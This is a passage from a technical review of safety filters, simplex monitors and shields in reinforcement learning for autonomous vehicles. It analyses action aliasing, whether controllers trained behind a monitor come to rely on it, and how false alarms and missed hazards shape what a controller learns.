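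| What the program stores | Action | Reward | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0 | 1.37 | 48.8 km/h, 18.6 m |
| Proposed action with a penalty *p* | 0 | 1.37 − *p* | 48.8 km/h, 18.6 m |
| Executed action | −3.4 | 1.37 | 48.8 km/h, 18.6 m |
| Executed action, plus a second record for the proposed one | −3.4 | 1.37 | 48.8 km/h, 18.6 m |
| | 0 | 1.39 (simulated) | 50 km/h, 18.6 m (simulated) |

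The first record is accurate as long as the monitor stays on, because proposing to hold speed here leads to moderate braking. With the monitor off, the same proposal would keep the car at 50 km/h. No crash follows such a proposal in training, so the controller cannot learn from crashes that the proposal is dangerous. The penalty in the second record provides the negative feedback that a crash would have given.

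The third record is accurate with or without a monitor, because braking at 3.4 m/s² has the same effect whichever component requested it. But the record omits the action the controller proposed, so the controller gets no direct signal that its choice was wrong.

Storing the executed action also works better with *off-policy* algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which can learn from actions that the current policy would not have chosen. *On-policy* algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn by making the policy's own recent choices more or less likely. PPO therefore also stores the probability with which the policy chose each action. If the monitor chose the action, that probability may be tiny, and the update is no longer based on a choice the policy made.

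The last option comes from Phan and colleagues' neural simplex architecture. The software simulates what the rejected action would have done, so the controller can learn about dangerous actions without carrying them out. Hamilton and colleagues left this option for future work, partly because it worked only with off-policy algorithms.

### Action aliasing

Suppose the controller gets into the same situation on three trips and proposes accelerations of −3.3, 0 and +3 m/s². The filter changes all three to −3.4, so without a penalty the stored next state and reward are identical, even though the first proposal was almost safe and the third would have accelerated the car towards the van. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*.

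Some filters replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If an action consists of an acceleration and a steering angle, the safe actions form a region on a plane, and the filter moves an unsafe proposal to the nearest point on the region's edge. All unsafe proposals on the same line perpendicular to the edge end up at the same point. The controller can still learn which point along the edge is best, but not how far outside the region its proposal was. At a corner, where two limits meet, the filter moves a whole wedge of proposals to one point, so the controller loses both kinds of information. A simplex monitor removes even more information, because it replaces every unsafe proposal in a given situation with the fallback's action.

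The missing information matters because many algorithms improve a policy by training two networks. The *actor* is the policy itself, and the *critic* estimates the return that an action will lead to. The training program shifts the actor's output slightly in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for −3.3, 0 and +3, so there is no such direction. If the best action were to brake at 5 m/s², a controller that currently proposes 0 would get no indication that it should brake.

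Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic* and illustrate it with a simulated four-rotor drone. After 50 updates, the actor's output was still outside the safe region, although the best action was inside it. Exploration can help because random variation may move a proposed action into the safe region, where the filter leaves it unchanged and its return differs. An inaccurate critic can also help, since its errors may create a slope where there should be none.

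### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Engineers can treat the filter as part of the *environment*, the world in which the controller acts. The critic then evaluates proposed actions, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. They can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. In that case the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the training program calculates how a change in the proposal affects the return in two steps:

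effect of proposal on return = (effect of executed action on return) × (effect of proposal on executed action)

In the example, the executed acceleration is the lower of the proposal and −3.4, so the second factor is 1 for a safe proposal and 0 for an unsafe one. Because the factors are multiplied, the controller learns nothing from an unsafe proposal, however good the critic is. A filter in the policy always causes this problem, but a filter in the environment causes it only to the extent that the critic is accurate.

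Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For algorithms that choose actions with some randomness and use a critic that rates situations instead of actions, the two versions also make identical updates at every step of training. They differ during training when the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in the same situation.

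One comparison used TD3, a deterministic algorithm, on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and keeping a building warm at low cost. With no remedy for aliasing, training worked about equally well on the pendulum whether the filter was part of the environment or part of the policy. On the other three tasks, putting the filter in the environment was clearly better, and several training runs with it in the policy failed to converge.

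The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalty = *w* × (proposed action − executed action)²

With *w* = 0.1, the proposals of −3.3, 0 and +3 receive penalties of 0.001, 1.2 and 4.1, so the critic's estimates now rise towards the safe region. A fixed penalty would be the same for all three, so it would distinguish safe proposals from unsafe ones but not near misses from gross errors. In earlier experiments that Markgraf and colleagues cite, proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones.

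A penalty in the reward does not help when the filter is in the policy, because the factor of zero remains. The training program can instead add a term that pulls each proposal towards the action that the filter executed. This pull stops at the edge of the safe region, so it can move the proposal only from 0 to −3.4. It also does not account for later parts of the trip. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate the sum of all future penalties. This critic can favour braking harder than the filter currently requires if that avoids later corrections.

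Both remedies improved the policy version on all four tasks, and the better of the two always did at least as well as the environment version with a penalty. The second critic was better on the balancing and heating tasks, where good performance and safety largely coincide. The direct pull was better for steering around obstacles, where the shortest route runs along the edge of the safe region, as when a car passes close to a parked van. The main comparison uses the best of four values of *w* for each remedy, which favours the remedies over the unmodified versions. Training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long.

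### What a perfect filter costs

Aliasing slows learning, but a controller trained behind a perfect filter need not end up worse than one that learned the safety rules another way. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

The definition starts from the states that count as failures, such as touching the van. The *safe set* contains every state from which some way of driving is certain to avoid failure forever. A car 5 metres from the van at 50 km/h has not crashed yet, but it is already outside the safe set. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the safe set. A *perfect filter* then has two properties:

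- Whatever the controller proposes, the filter executes a safe action.
- If the proposed action is safe, the filter executes it unchanged.

The theorem has three parts. First, the vehicle stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the controller proposes. Second, any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. Third, if the trained policy's return is within *ε* of the best possible with the filter, then the policy, when run with the same filter, achieves a return within *ε* of that of the best policy that never risks a failure.

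The proof of the third part compares two equations for *V*(*s*), the best expected return from state *s*. For a controller that may choose only safe actions, the equation is

*V*(*s*) = max over safe actions *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × expected *V*(next state) ]

where *r* is the reward and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A controller behind a filter may propose anything, but the car carries out the filter's output *φ*(*s*, *a*):

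*V*(*s*) = max over all proposals *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*)) + *γ* × expected *V*(next state) ]

The filter always outputs a safe action (the first property), and the controller can get any safe action by proposing it (the second). Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, so the equations are the same. Such an equation has only one solution because *γ* is less than 1, so the best returns are equal.

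For example, suppose gentle braking is safe and worth 10, hard braking is safe and worth 6, and the filter replaces the unsafe option of holding speed with hard braking. Proposing to hold speed is then worth 6, and the best proposal is worth 10, the same as without the unsafe option. The filter's poor substitute doesn't matter because the controller can learn to propose gentle braking itself.

The theorem depends on several assumptions.

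- Every training trip starts in the safe set, since no filter can rescue a car that starts 5 metres from the van at 50 km/h.
- The rewards, the filter and the way the world responds to actions stay the same over time. A software update to the filter or worn brakes would break this assumption.
- Rewards are bounded, and the quantities involved meet some technical conditions that make their averages well defined.
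- A perfect filter exists, and the safe set is not empty. In traffic, this requires limits on what other drivers can do, like those in RSS.

Convergence also requires that the algorithm can still explore enough with the filter in place. Even without a filter, few algorithms that train large neural networks are guaranteed to find the best policy. Action aliasing is one way practice can fall short of the theorem, because it can leave training with no gradient towards the best policy even when that policy exists. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

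They also trained a simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square of walls. With one filter, which used a form of the backup test, the car had no collisions in five training runs of each task. Its final return matched that of unfiltered training on the first task and exceeded it on the second. However, the fallback had already been trained in simulation for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task, and the collision count excludes any collisions during that earlier training.

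The theorem requires the same filter to stay on after training, but it doesn't require the controller's proposals to be safe. Suppose hard braking is the best action at some point. One controller proposes it. Another proposes full throttle, and the filter substitutes hard braking. Both earn the same return, so both can be optimal, even though the second would crash without the filter.

A penalty for proposing unsafe actions breaks this tie. The best safe policy never proposes them, so it incurs no penalty, while a controller that keeps proposing them earns a lower return. With a perfect filter and a perfectly trained controller, even a tiny penalty would therefore remove reliance on the filter without lowering the return. Experiments show that real training often falls short of this.

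### Switching the monitor off after training

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, monitor and stored data. The tasks were keeping a pendulum upright and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions; none involved driving. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. After training, each controller made 100 attempts with the monitor on and 100 with it off.

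The table shows how often PPO-trained controllers docked successfully with and without a monitor. Each monitor uses either precomputed limits or a simulation of the fallback.

| Monitor | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, precomputed | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 60% / 55% | 94% / 93% |
| Simplex, simulated | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 50% / 44% | 89% / 92% |
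| Barrier filter, precomputed | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 68% / 54% | 89% / 89% |
| Barrier filter, simulated | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 3% / 0% | 3% / 0% |

With the simulated simplex monitor, unpenalised controllers succeeded in 92% of 2D dockings with the monitor and 34% without it. The penalty only partly closed this gap. In 3D, penalised controllers did equally well with or without the monitor for three of the four monitors. The fourth intervened at almost every step and kept even good controllers from docking, so its results can't be used to judge whether controllers relied on it.

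In the same experiment, controllers trained without a monitor also did much better once they had one, succeeding in 73% of attempts with it and 27% without. The fall from 92% to 34% is therefore not clear evidence that training with the monitor made controllers dependent on it. Hamilton and colleagues state that dependence can arise only in controllers trained with a monitor, but the controllers trained without one were also dependent by the researchers' own test, which compares performance with and without a monitor. With the monitor off, the controllers trained with it did slightly better than those trained without it.

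The lack of a penalty for speeding seems to have mattered more. Controllers that trained without a monitor but were penalized for exceeding the speed limit docked successfully in 91% of attempts with the monitor and 93% without it. This fits the paper's broader conclusion that a well-designed reward generally matters more than keeping the controller safe during training.

The size of the penalty may explain why it worked so unevenly. Controllers lost 0.001 of reward for each step in which the monitor intervened, but at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. In 2D, the simulated simplex monitor seems to have kept the spacecraft below the limit, so its controllers received only the smaller penalty. The average attempt had 108 interventions, which reduced the reward by about 0.11, while docking added 1. Hamilton and colleagues did not test penalties of other sizes.

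Docking success can also hide a controller's reliance on its monitor. In 2D, the success rate was 85% with the precomputed simplex monitor and 83% without it, but the unpenalised controllers broke the speed limit on an average of 155 of 230 steps when they flew without the monitor. The penalised controllers broke it on about one step in 703. The barrier filter's penalised controllers still docked in 80% of attempts without the filter, but they were speeding for more than a third of the time.

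Chance also affects the figures. For each of the four monitor types, the researchers trained a fresh set of controllers without a monitor as a comparison. These four sets should have done about equally well when flown without a monitor, but their success rates in 2D ranged from 20% to 47%. A difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two monitors may therefore be due to chance. The researchers infer from large standard deviations that only some controllers became dependent on the monitor. This inference does not work for docking success, because the average of a yes-or-no result determines its standard deviation.

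Storing the executed action was the worst option for PPO. Controllers trained this way docked in at most 3% of attempts, with or without a monitor. On the pendulum task, they kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the monitor, but for only 65 on average without it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the interventions kept the controllers from exploring enough. Another likely cause is the mismatch between the policy and the stored actions. With one monitor, the average correction was about 13 units of thrust. The thrusters could produce only 1 unit in each direction, so the network must have been outputting actions they could not carry out.

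The other PPO controllers all learned to keep the pendulum upright, and the monitor never had to intervene in their final tests. The reward was highest with the pendulum upright, so doing the task well also kept it safe. The results for SAC are harder to interpret because its controllers rarely docked. The researchers attribute this partly to a reward designed with PPO in mind, so the experiment is weak evidence about which kind of algorithm leads to more reliance on the monitor.

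### Removing a shield

Some monitors remove unsafe actions before the controller chooses. The proposed and executed actions are then always the same, but the controller never experiences the blocked actions. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of monitor, called a shield, in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where each player steers a growing snake and must avoid collisions.

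For each available action, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a set number of steps. It blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one, so at least one action always remains. Earlier shields did this in advance for every possible situation, which takes too much time and memory in a large game. An *online* shield calculates the risks only for the next junction, while the snake is still on its way there, and considers every move the other player could make in the meantime.

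The method has no upper limit on its computing time, so the player must be able to wait for the shield to finish. It therefore suits occasional decisions, such as choosing a route, better than a driving controller that chooses a new action ten times a second.

Könighofer and colleagues compared three ways of training agents. The first used no shield, so the agents learned from the penalties for their mistakes. The second used a shield that only blocked actions. The third used an *informed* shield, which also gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action. Both shields improved performance during training. But in most experiments, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one. This also happened with informed shields, and the researchers conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

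The Snake results are stronger evidence of a harmful effect than the docking results, because they compare shielded players with players trained without a shield. They also show that a negative reward for blocked actions does not reliably prevent the problem. But Snake is a simple game with few possible moves, so the size of the effect may be very different for a car.

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) explain that a safety filter has to stay on because its guarantee covers the actions it outputs, not the ones the controller proposes. They try to train a controller that needs no filter while driving. The network takes one training step towards the example it is imitating, then several that pull its actions towards those the filter would have chosen. In a simulated racing task, this cut the share of runs with a safety violation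 from 15% to 1%, with lap times as fast as those of ordinary imitation. Adding a penalty to the training objective instead left about six times as many violations as this method, even at the best setting.

The method's mathematical conditions did not hold in the racing task, and Cao and Borrelli attribute the improvement to the situations the car experienced during training. Violations in 1% of runs are also far too frequent for a car to drive without a monitor.

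### When reliance matters

A controller's reliance on its monitor is not always a problem, because a vehicle normally keeps the monitor on. For example, a controller might keep requesting slightly more speed than the law allows and leave a speed limiter to hold the car at the limit. If the limiter fails, the car goes a little too fast. Reliance is much more serious if the controller has learned to leave braking to the monitor.

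One reason is that the more often a controller relies on the monitor, the more often the vehicle is exposed to equipment failures, which can happen even when the monitor's verdicts are correct. Suppose the monitor's computer or its connection to the brakes fails once in every 100,000 times the car needs it. If the controller needs the monitor once every 10,000 km, such failures cause one crash per billion km. If the controller has learned to use the monitor for routine braking instead of as a backup, waiting for it at every queue of traffic, about once per km, the same failure rate causes one crash every 100,000 km.

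Reliance can also make a monitor look better than it is. In the earlier example, the old controller got into 100 hazards and crashed 22 times, for a coverage of 78%. Suppose that after training with the monitor, the controller gets into another 900 hazards over the same distance, and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes. A developer who reported only coverage would present this as an improvement, because coverage rises to about 97%, even though the number of crashes rises from 22 to 31.

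A third problem appears when engineers change the monitor. A controller that has learned to drive towards an obstacle until the monitor brakes will get closer to it if the new monitor brakes later. The theorem by Oh and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires the same filter in training and in use. Developers who want to reuse a controller in another vehicle, or update the monitor separately, have more reason to train the controller not to rely on the monitor than developers who always replace both together.

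Developers can test whether a controller relies on its monitor by switching the monitor off in a simulator, provided they compare the results with those of a controller trained without one. On the road, where switching the monitor off would be dangerous, they can record how often and how strongly it changes the controller's actions. If these corrections become more frequent after retraining while the hazards on the road stay the same, the controller may be relying more on the monitor.

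## What false alarms and missed hazards teach the controller

A controller can learn the best safe policy behind a perfect filter, but the proof assumes that the filter never changes a safe action. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) need the same assumption in *Turning Safety into Competence* to extend the result to two-robot games. A real monitor interrupts some safe manoeuvres and lets some dangerous ones continue. If it is active during training, the controller gets less reward for safe manoeuvres than it would without the monitor, and more for dangerous ones that the monitor usually stops in time.

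### A safe merge that the monitor sometimes blocks

Suppose a car on a slip road can merge into a gap in the traffic or wait for a larger one. The numbers in this example are invented. A completed merge earns a reward of 1.0 and waiting earns 0.8. If the monitor brakes during the merge, the car loses time and earns only 0.5. The training program also subtracts a penalty *c* for each intervention, to keep the controller from relying on the monitor.

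The gap is large enough, so every alarm is false. If the monitor raises one with probability *q*, an attempted merge is worth

(1 − *q*) × 1.0 + *q* × (0.5 − *c*) = 1 − *q*(0.5 + *c*)

on average. The controller does better by waiting once this falls below 0.8, which happens when

*q* > 0.2 / (0.5 + *c*)

Without a penalty, the monitor can interrupt up to 40% of merges before waiting becomes the better choice. A penalty of *c* = 0.5 lowers this limit to 20%, and *c* = 1 lowers it to 13%.

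The relevant false-alarm rate is the one for the specific manoeuvre, which can be far higher than the monitor's average. If one manoeuvre in 100 is a merge, a monitor that wrongly interrupts half of all merges and nothing else has an average false-positive rate of only 0.5%, yet the controller will stop merging. Rates per frame are even more misleading, because a merge lasts many frames and one false alarm is enough to interrupt it. False alarms are also probably more common during merges, when the car drives close to others at a different speed.

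Waiting makes sense as long as the same monitor stays in the car, because a car that keeps braking on a slip road is worse off than one that waits. More training with that monitor therefore won't remove the over-caution. If developers later fixed the monitor but kept the controller, the controller would go on waiting at gaps it could now use.

### A risky merge that the monitor usually rescues

Now suppose the car can also squeeze into a smaller gap. This saves time and earns 1.2, but in 2% of attempts it creates a hazard. A crash costs 50. Without a monitor, the risky merge is worth

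0.98 × 1.2 − 0.02 × 50 = 0.176

so a controller trained without one would learn to avoid it.

With a monitor that catches 95% of the hazards, always brakes in time and raises no false alarms, the value is

0.98 × 1.2 + 0.02 × 0.95 × (0.5 − *c*) − 0.02 × 0.05 × 50 = 1.1355 − 0.019*c*

With no penalty, the risky merge is worth about 1.14, more than the safe merge, so the controller learns to make it. It then crashes once in 1,000 attempts, whereas it would never have crashed with the safe merge.

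The effect depends awkwardly on recall. The table shows what the controller learns at different levels of recall when there is no penalty.

| Recall | Value of the risky merge | Merge the controller learns | Crashes per 1,000 merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | Safe | 0 |
| 80% | 0.98 | Safe | 0 |
| 85% | 1.03 | Risky | 3 |
| 95% | 1.14 | Risky | 1 |
| 99% | 1.18 | Risky | 0.2 |

When the monitor has 80% recall, it misses too many hazards for the risky merge to be worthwhile, so the controller avoids it. At 85%, the controller starts merging, and crashes rise from zero to three. Further improvements reduce crashes, but only perfect recall brings them back to zero. Retraining a controller with a better monitor could therefore make the car less safe.

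A penalty for interventions makes the risky merge less attractive, but it also makes false alarms on the safe merge more costly.

| Penalty *c* | Value of the risky merge | False-alarm chance at which waiting beats the safe merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.04 | 3.6% |
| 7.2 | 1.00 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.9% |

The penalty has to exceed about 7.1 before the risky merge is worth less than the safe one, because the monitor catches a hazard in only 1.9% of risky merges and so the controller is rarely penalized. At that level, a false-alarm chance of about 2.6% is enough to make waiting better than the safe merge.

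False alarms can also teach the controller to prefer the risky merge. Suppose the safe merge takes the car further along the slip road, where the monitor sometimes mistakes the crash barrier for an obstacle. With a penalty of 10 and false alarms on 1% of safe merges, the safe merge is worth 0.895, while the risky one is still worth 0.95. If false alarms affected both merges equally, the safe one would still be worth more.

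Developers could instead leave *c* at zero and raise the penalty for a crash from 50 to more than 186. The risky merge would then be worth less than the safe one, and the controller would still tolerate false alarms on 40% of safe merges. But the controller learns about this penalty only by crashing. If it tries the risky merge 500 times in training, it has a 61% chance of never crashing. In that case, the risky merge appears to be worth about 1.19, however large the penalty.

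### Experience that the monitor removes

These calculations assume that the controller tries every option often enough to learn its true value. A monitor can prevent this because, when it blocks an action, the controller observes only the outcome of the intervention.

An early false alarm can have a lasting effect. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the monitor falsely flags 5% of safe merges. A safe merge is then worth 0.925 on average and waiting is worth 0.8, so the controller should merge. But if one of its first five attempts sets off a false alarm, its average for merging after those five is only 0.7. A controller that always picks the option with the best average would then stop merging and never correct its estimate. The chance of at least one false alarm in five attempts is 23%. Random exploration reduces the problem, though a controller usually explores less as training goes on.

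When the monitor blocks a manoeuvre, the controller also gets no experience of what comes after it. If the car never completes a merge, the controller gets no practice driving in the faster traffic beyond.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) recognised this trade-off early on in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. They note that a shield may restrict exploration and lead to worse policies, and that taking small risks in the short term may reduce risk in the long term. Their shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by an adjustable strictness *δ* between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest available action. For example, if the safest action has a 1% chance of ending badly, *δ* = 0.2 permits risks up to 5%, while *δ* = 1 permits only the safest action.

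The problem is worse if the shield has to learn the risks from the same exploration that it restricts. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a cautious shield of this kind cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one it has too little data on. It blocks both, so it may never collect the data that would show the second to be safe. In one of their simulated tasks, an ant has to get past a predator to reach a goal. Agents whose shield was recalculated every 250 training trips ended up with an average reward of −10.7, and 9.7% of their trips were unsafe. With 1,500 trips between updates, the average reward was 6.2 and 3.7% of trips were unsafe. One likely reason is that the early updates used too little data and blocked routes that the agent still needed to explore.

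### Whether training on alerts lowers coverage further

A monitor's coverage can fall as a controller improves, even if the monitor isn't used in training. In 2022 Terrosi and colleagues asked whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make coverage fall further. The question is still open, with plausible arguments on both sides.

The monitor would catch a smaller share of hazards if the controller learned mainly from its alerts. Suppose the controller gets into 100 hazards and the monitor catches 90. Training penalises each alert, and the controller learns to avoid 80% of the hazards that cause one. The monitor then catches 18 hazards and still misses 10, so its recall falls from 90% to 64%. The number of crashes stays at 10, because the missed hazards still end in crashes. It would rise if the controller also found new dangerous manoeuvres that don't trigger the monitor, such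 as pulling out from behind a lorry that blocks the monitor's sensors. Training wouldn't penalise such a manoeuvre until it ended in a crash.

Coverage would rise if the controller learned mainly from crashes. In the merge example, a missed hazard lowers the reward by 50, while a caught one lowers it only by the lost time and the penalty. Enough crashes in training would therefore push the controller hardest to avoid the hazards that the monitor misses. If it avoided 8 of the 10 missed hazards and half of the 90 caught ones, the monitor would catch 45 of the remaining 47, or 96%. The controller's reliance on the monitor can also raise coverage, but without making the car safer.

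The balance probably depends on how often crashes occur in training and how heavily the reward counts them. A simulator can produce many crashes. On a real vehicle, developers use a monitor to avoid crashes, so alerts may be nearly the only feedback about danger.

An experiment would have to train several controllers with alerts and several without, all for the same length of time, and then measure the same monitor's coverage on each. Without the controllers trained without alerts, researchers could not separate the effect of the alerts from the fall in coverage that can happen anyway.

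### Driving experiments

In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained a controller to follow another car on a simulated motorway, with the highest reward for staying two seconds behind it. Their monitor has two rules, called safety cages, that set a minimum level of braking.

One rule sets the minimum braking from the headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. It requires 20% of full braking at 1.6 seconds, 50% at 1 second and 100% at half a second. The other rule uses time to collision, and its minimum rises from zero at 2.5 seconds to full braking at 1 second. The car applies the highest of these two minimums and the controller's own braking. In the main version, the controller also lost 0.1 of reward for each step in which it breached a cage, about a tenth of the maximum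 reward per step.

Without the cages, the controller crashed 30 times during training. With them, it never crashed and reached its best performance sooner. With the cages but no penalty, it learned more slowly than with both.

The researchers then switched the cages off and tested each controller for up to 10 hours of driving. Neither the controller trained with cages nor the one trained without them crashed. The controller trained with cages had a longer minimum headway, at 1.69 seconds compared with 1.53, which the researchers count in favour of the cages. But its smallest gap was shorter, at 13.4 metres compared with 15.3, so the evidence that it drove more safely is weak.

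The difference was much larger for a deliberately undersized neural network, which crashed in all 120 test trips when trained without cages. It never crashed when trained with them, though its headway once fell to 0.79 seconds. In this case, the controller had learned to drive safely from the monitor instead of relying on it.

The task was unlikely to reveal over-caution. At 100 km/h, the headway rule brakes whenever the gap is under 44 metres, even if the car ahead is driving steadily, so many of its alarms could be false. But the reward already favoured a two-second gap, which is too long to trigger the rule, so a well-trained controller had no incentive to follow more closely. Both full-sized controllers kept an average headway of 2.0 seconds. In the merge example, by contrast, the false alarms occur during the manoeuvre that earns the most reward.

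Ferlez and colleagues also tested training with their steering filter, ShieldNN, in the CARLA simulator, on a curved road with stationary pedestrians in the car's way. They trained one controller with the filter on and another with it off. The first hit only three pedestrians in all of training and earned 28% more reward than the second, which still hit a pedestrian in 47% of its trips by the end of training. Each controller then drove 200 test trips with the filter on and 200 with it off.

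| Share of trips in which the car hit a pedestrian | Trained with the filter | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 0% | 0% |
| Filter off | 44% | 8.5% |
| Filter off, pedestrians moved slightly | 60% | 34% |

With the filter off, the controller trained with it was about five times as likely to hit a pedestrian as the one trained without it. The undersized car-following network showed the opposite result. One possible reason is that the cage penalty discouraged close following, while the reward described for ShieldNN contains no penalty for steering corrections. The penalty may not be the cause, because the tasks and learning algorithms also differ and the ShieldNN comparison has only one controller of each kind.

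The filter that Ferlez and colleagues tested keeps the car at least 4 metres from a pedestrian, although a collision becomes possible only at about 2.3 metres. Some of its corrections must therefore have been unnecessary, but the researchers did not count them.

The filter also ignores kerbs. By the end of training, the controller with the filter hit the kerb in 30% of trips, compared with 8% for the one without it. Ferlez and colleagues suggest that the filter steers the car away from pedestrians and towards the edge of the road. It is less likely that the controller learned to take risks that the filter misses, because hitting the kerb ended the trip and carried a 100-point penalty.

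A filter can also help with a manoeuvre at the limits of control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that learns to drift around bends with its rear tyres sliding. The learned part chooses how tight a curve to follow and estimates how slippery the road is. A predictive safety filter adjusts the curve to keep the car within 1.5 metres of its path, and a conventional controller then calculates the steering and drive force.

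With the filter, the car's average distance from the path was 26.0% smaller than without it, and its average heading error was 41.7% smaller. The filter was on in both training and testing, so these figures don't separate what the controller learned from what the filter corrected. Three sample trips suggest that the controller did learn, since the filter's corrections were large early in training and small at the end. The filter's predictions were imperfect, and early on the car still drifted so far off course that the trip had to end.

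Zhou and colleagues suggest that, after enough training, developers could leave the filter out to save computing time, but they did not test the car without it. They also did not measure how often the filter changed a curve that would have been safe.

A fixed threshold may be too strict in light traffic and too lenient in heavy traffic. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, varies it during the trip. Each action has a risk cost based on how close the car is to others, and each trip has a total budget for these costs. The permitted cost per action is

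threshold = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × traffic factor

where the traffic factor lies between 0 and 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the threshold in light traffic starts at 0.1. If the car has used only 3 after 50 steps, it rises to 7/50 = 0.14. The paper describes the threshold as tightening when the budget runs down. But if every executed action passes the test, the budget part of the formula can only stay the same or rise, so any tightening has to come from the traffic factor.

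Averaged over four simulated driving tasks, the filter cut the collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. However, the published tables give identical standard deviations for collision rate, proximity risk and distance. That is hard to believe for three different quantities, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

Tomashevskiy added the filter to a controller that had already finished training, so the experiment provides no evidence about what a controller learns from an adaptive threshold. During training, such a threshold might lead the filter to block a merge early in a trip and permit the same merge later, when more of the budget is left per step. The controller couldn't learn to tell the two cases apart unless it received the remaining budget as an input.

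None of these four studies reports a false-positive rate or varies it while keeping the rest of the training the same, so they can't show how much over-caution false alarms cause in a driving controller.

### Varying the shield deliberately

Brorholt and colleagues come closer to such a test, though not with cars. They varied how many steps ahead their shield checked during training and repeated each setting 100 times. Checking further ahead catches more distant dangers but also blocks more actions.

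In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of disaster. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, it missed the hazard and the agent learned to take the dangerous road. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of trips, the same as without a shield. When the shield looked ahead 100 steps or more, enough to cover the whole road, the policy was never unsafe, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

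In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The results changed more gradually.

| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 steps ahead | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 steps ahead | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps ahead | 1.24 | 1.5% |
| Given the true risks | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The last row is for a shield that was given the true probabilities instead of estimating them from experience. Its agents were about as safe as those with a learned shield that looked 100 steps ahead, but they collected more than twice as much reward. The learned shield uses worst-case estimates wherever it lacks data, so the difference roughly measures how much reward agents lose to needless blocking, although the true probabilities also help the shield find the safest options.

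These are small artificial tasks with at most 2,000 possible situations. A car's monitor also makes errors that a longer look-ahead would not fix, such as mistaking a bush for a pedestrian.

### Adaptive shields

An adaptive shield addresses the lack of data about blocked actions by becoming less cautious as its estimates improve. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible outcomes of each action are known, but not their probabilities. While the agent explores, the software counts the outcomes, calculates a range for each probability, and recalculates the shield at regular intervals.

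The data so far might put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, when the highest acceptable risk is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper end of the range and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower end and permits it. More data narrows the range until both shields make the same decision.

The robust shield can prevent this because it keeps the agent from gathering data on the actions it blocks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it. This is reasonable in a simulated car as a way to find out which alarms are false, but on a road it would mean deliberately overriding the monitor.

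Caution towards unfamiliar actions can also reduce safety. In a task where one aircraft had to avoid another, the robust shield did not always produce the safer policy. The agent found an imperfect route early, and the data it collected there made the route seem less risky than unexplored alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on this route even if a safer one existed.

Each shield update also changes the conditions under which the agent learns. In three of the five tasks, performance dropped after updates, then recovered as the agent adapted to the new shield. A driving controller would need similar retraining whenever developers changed its monitor's threshold.

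### Smooth blending

Abrupt interventions tell the controller little about how to improve, partly because many different proposals lead to the same fallback action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, address this by mixing the two actions:

executed action = (1 − *λ*) × proposed action + *λ* × fallback action

The weight *λ* is 0 when the system is clearly safe and rises to 1 at the safety limit. If *m* is the remaining safety margin on a scale from 1 to 0, then

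*λ* = (e^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1) / (e^*p* − 1)

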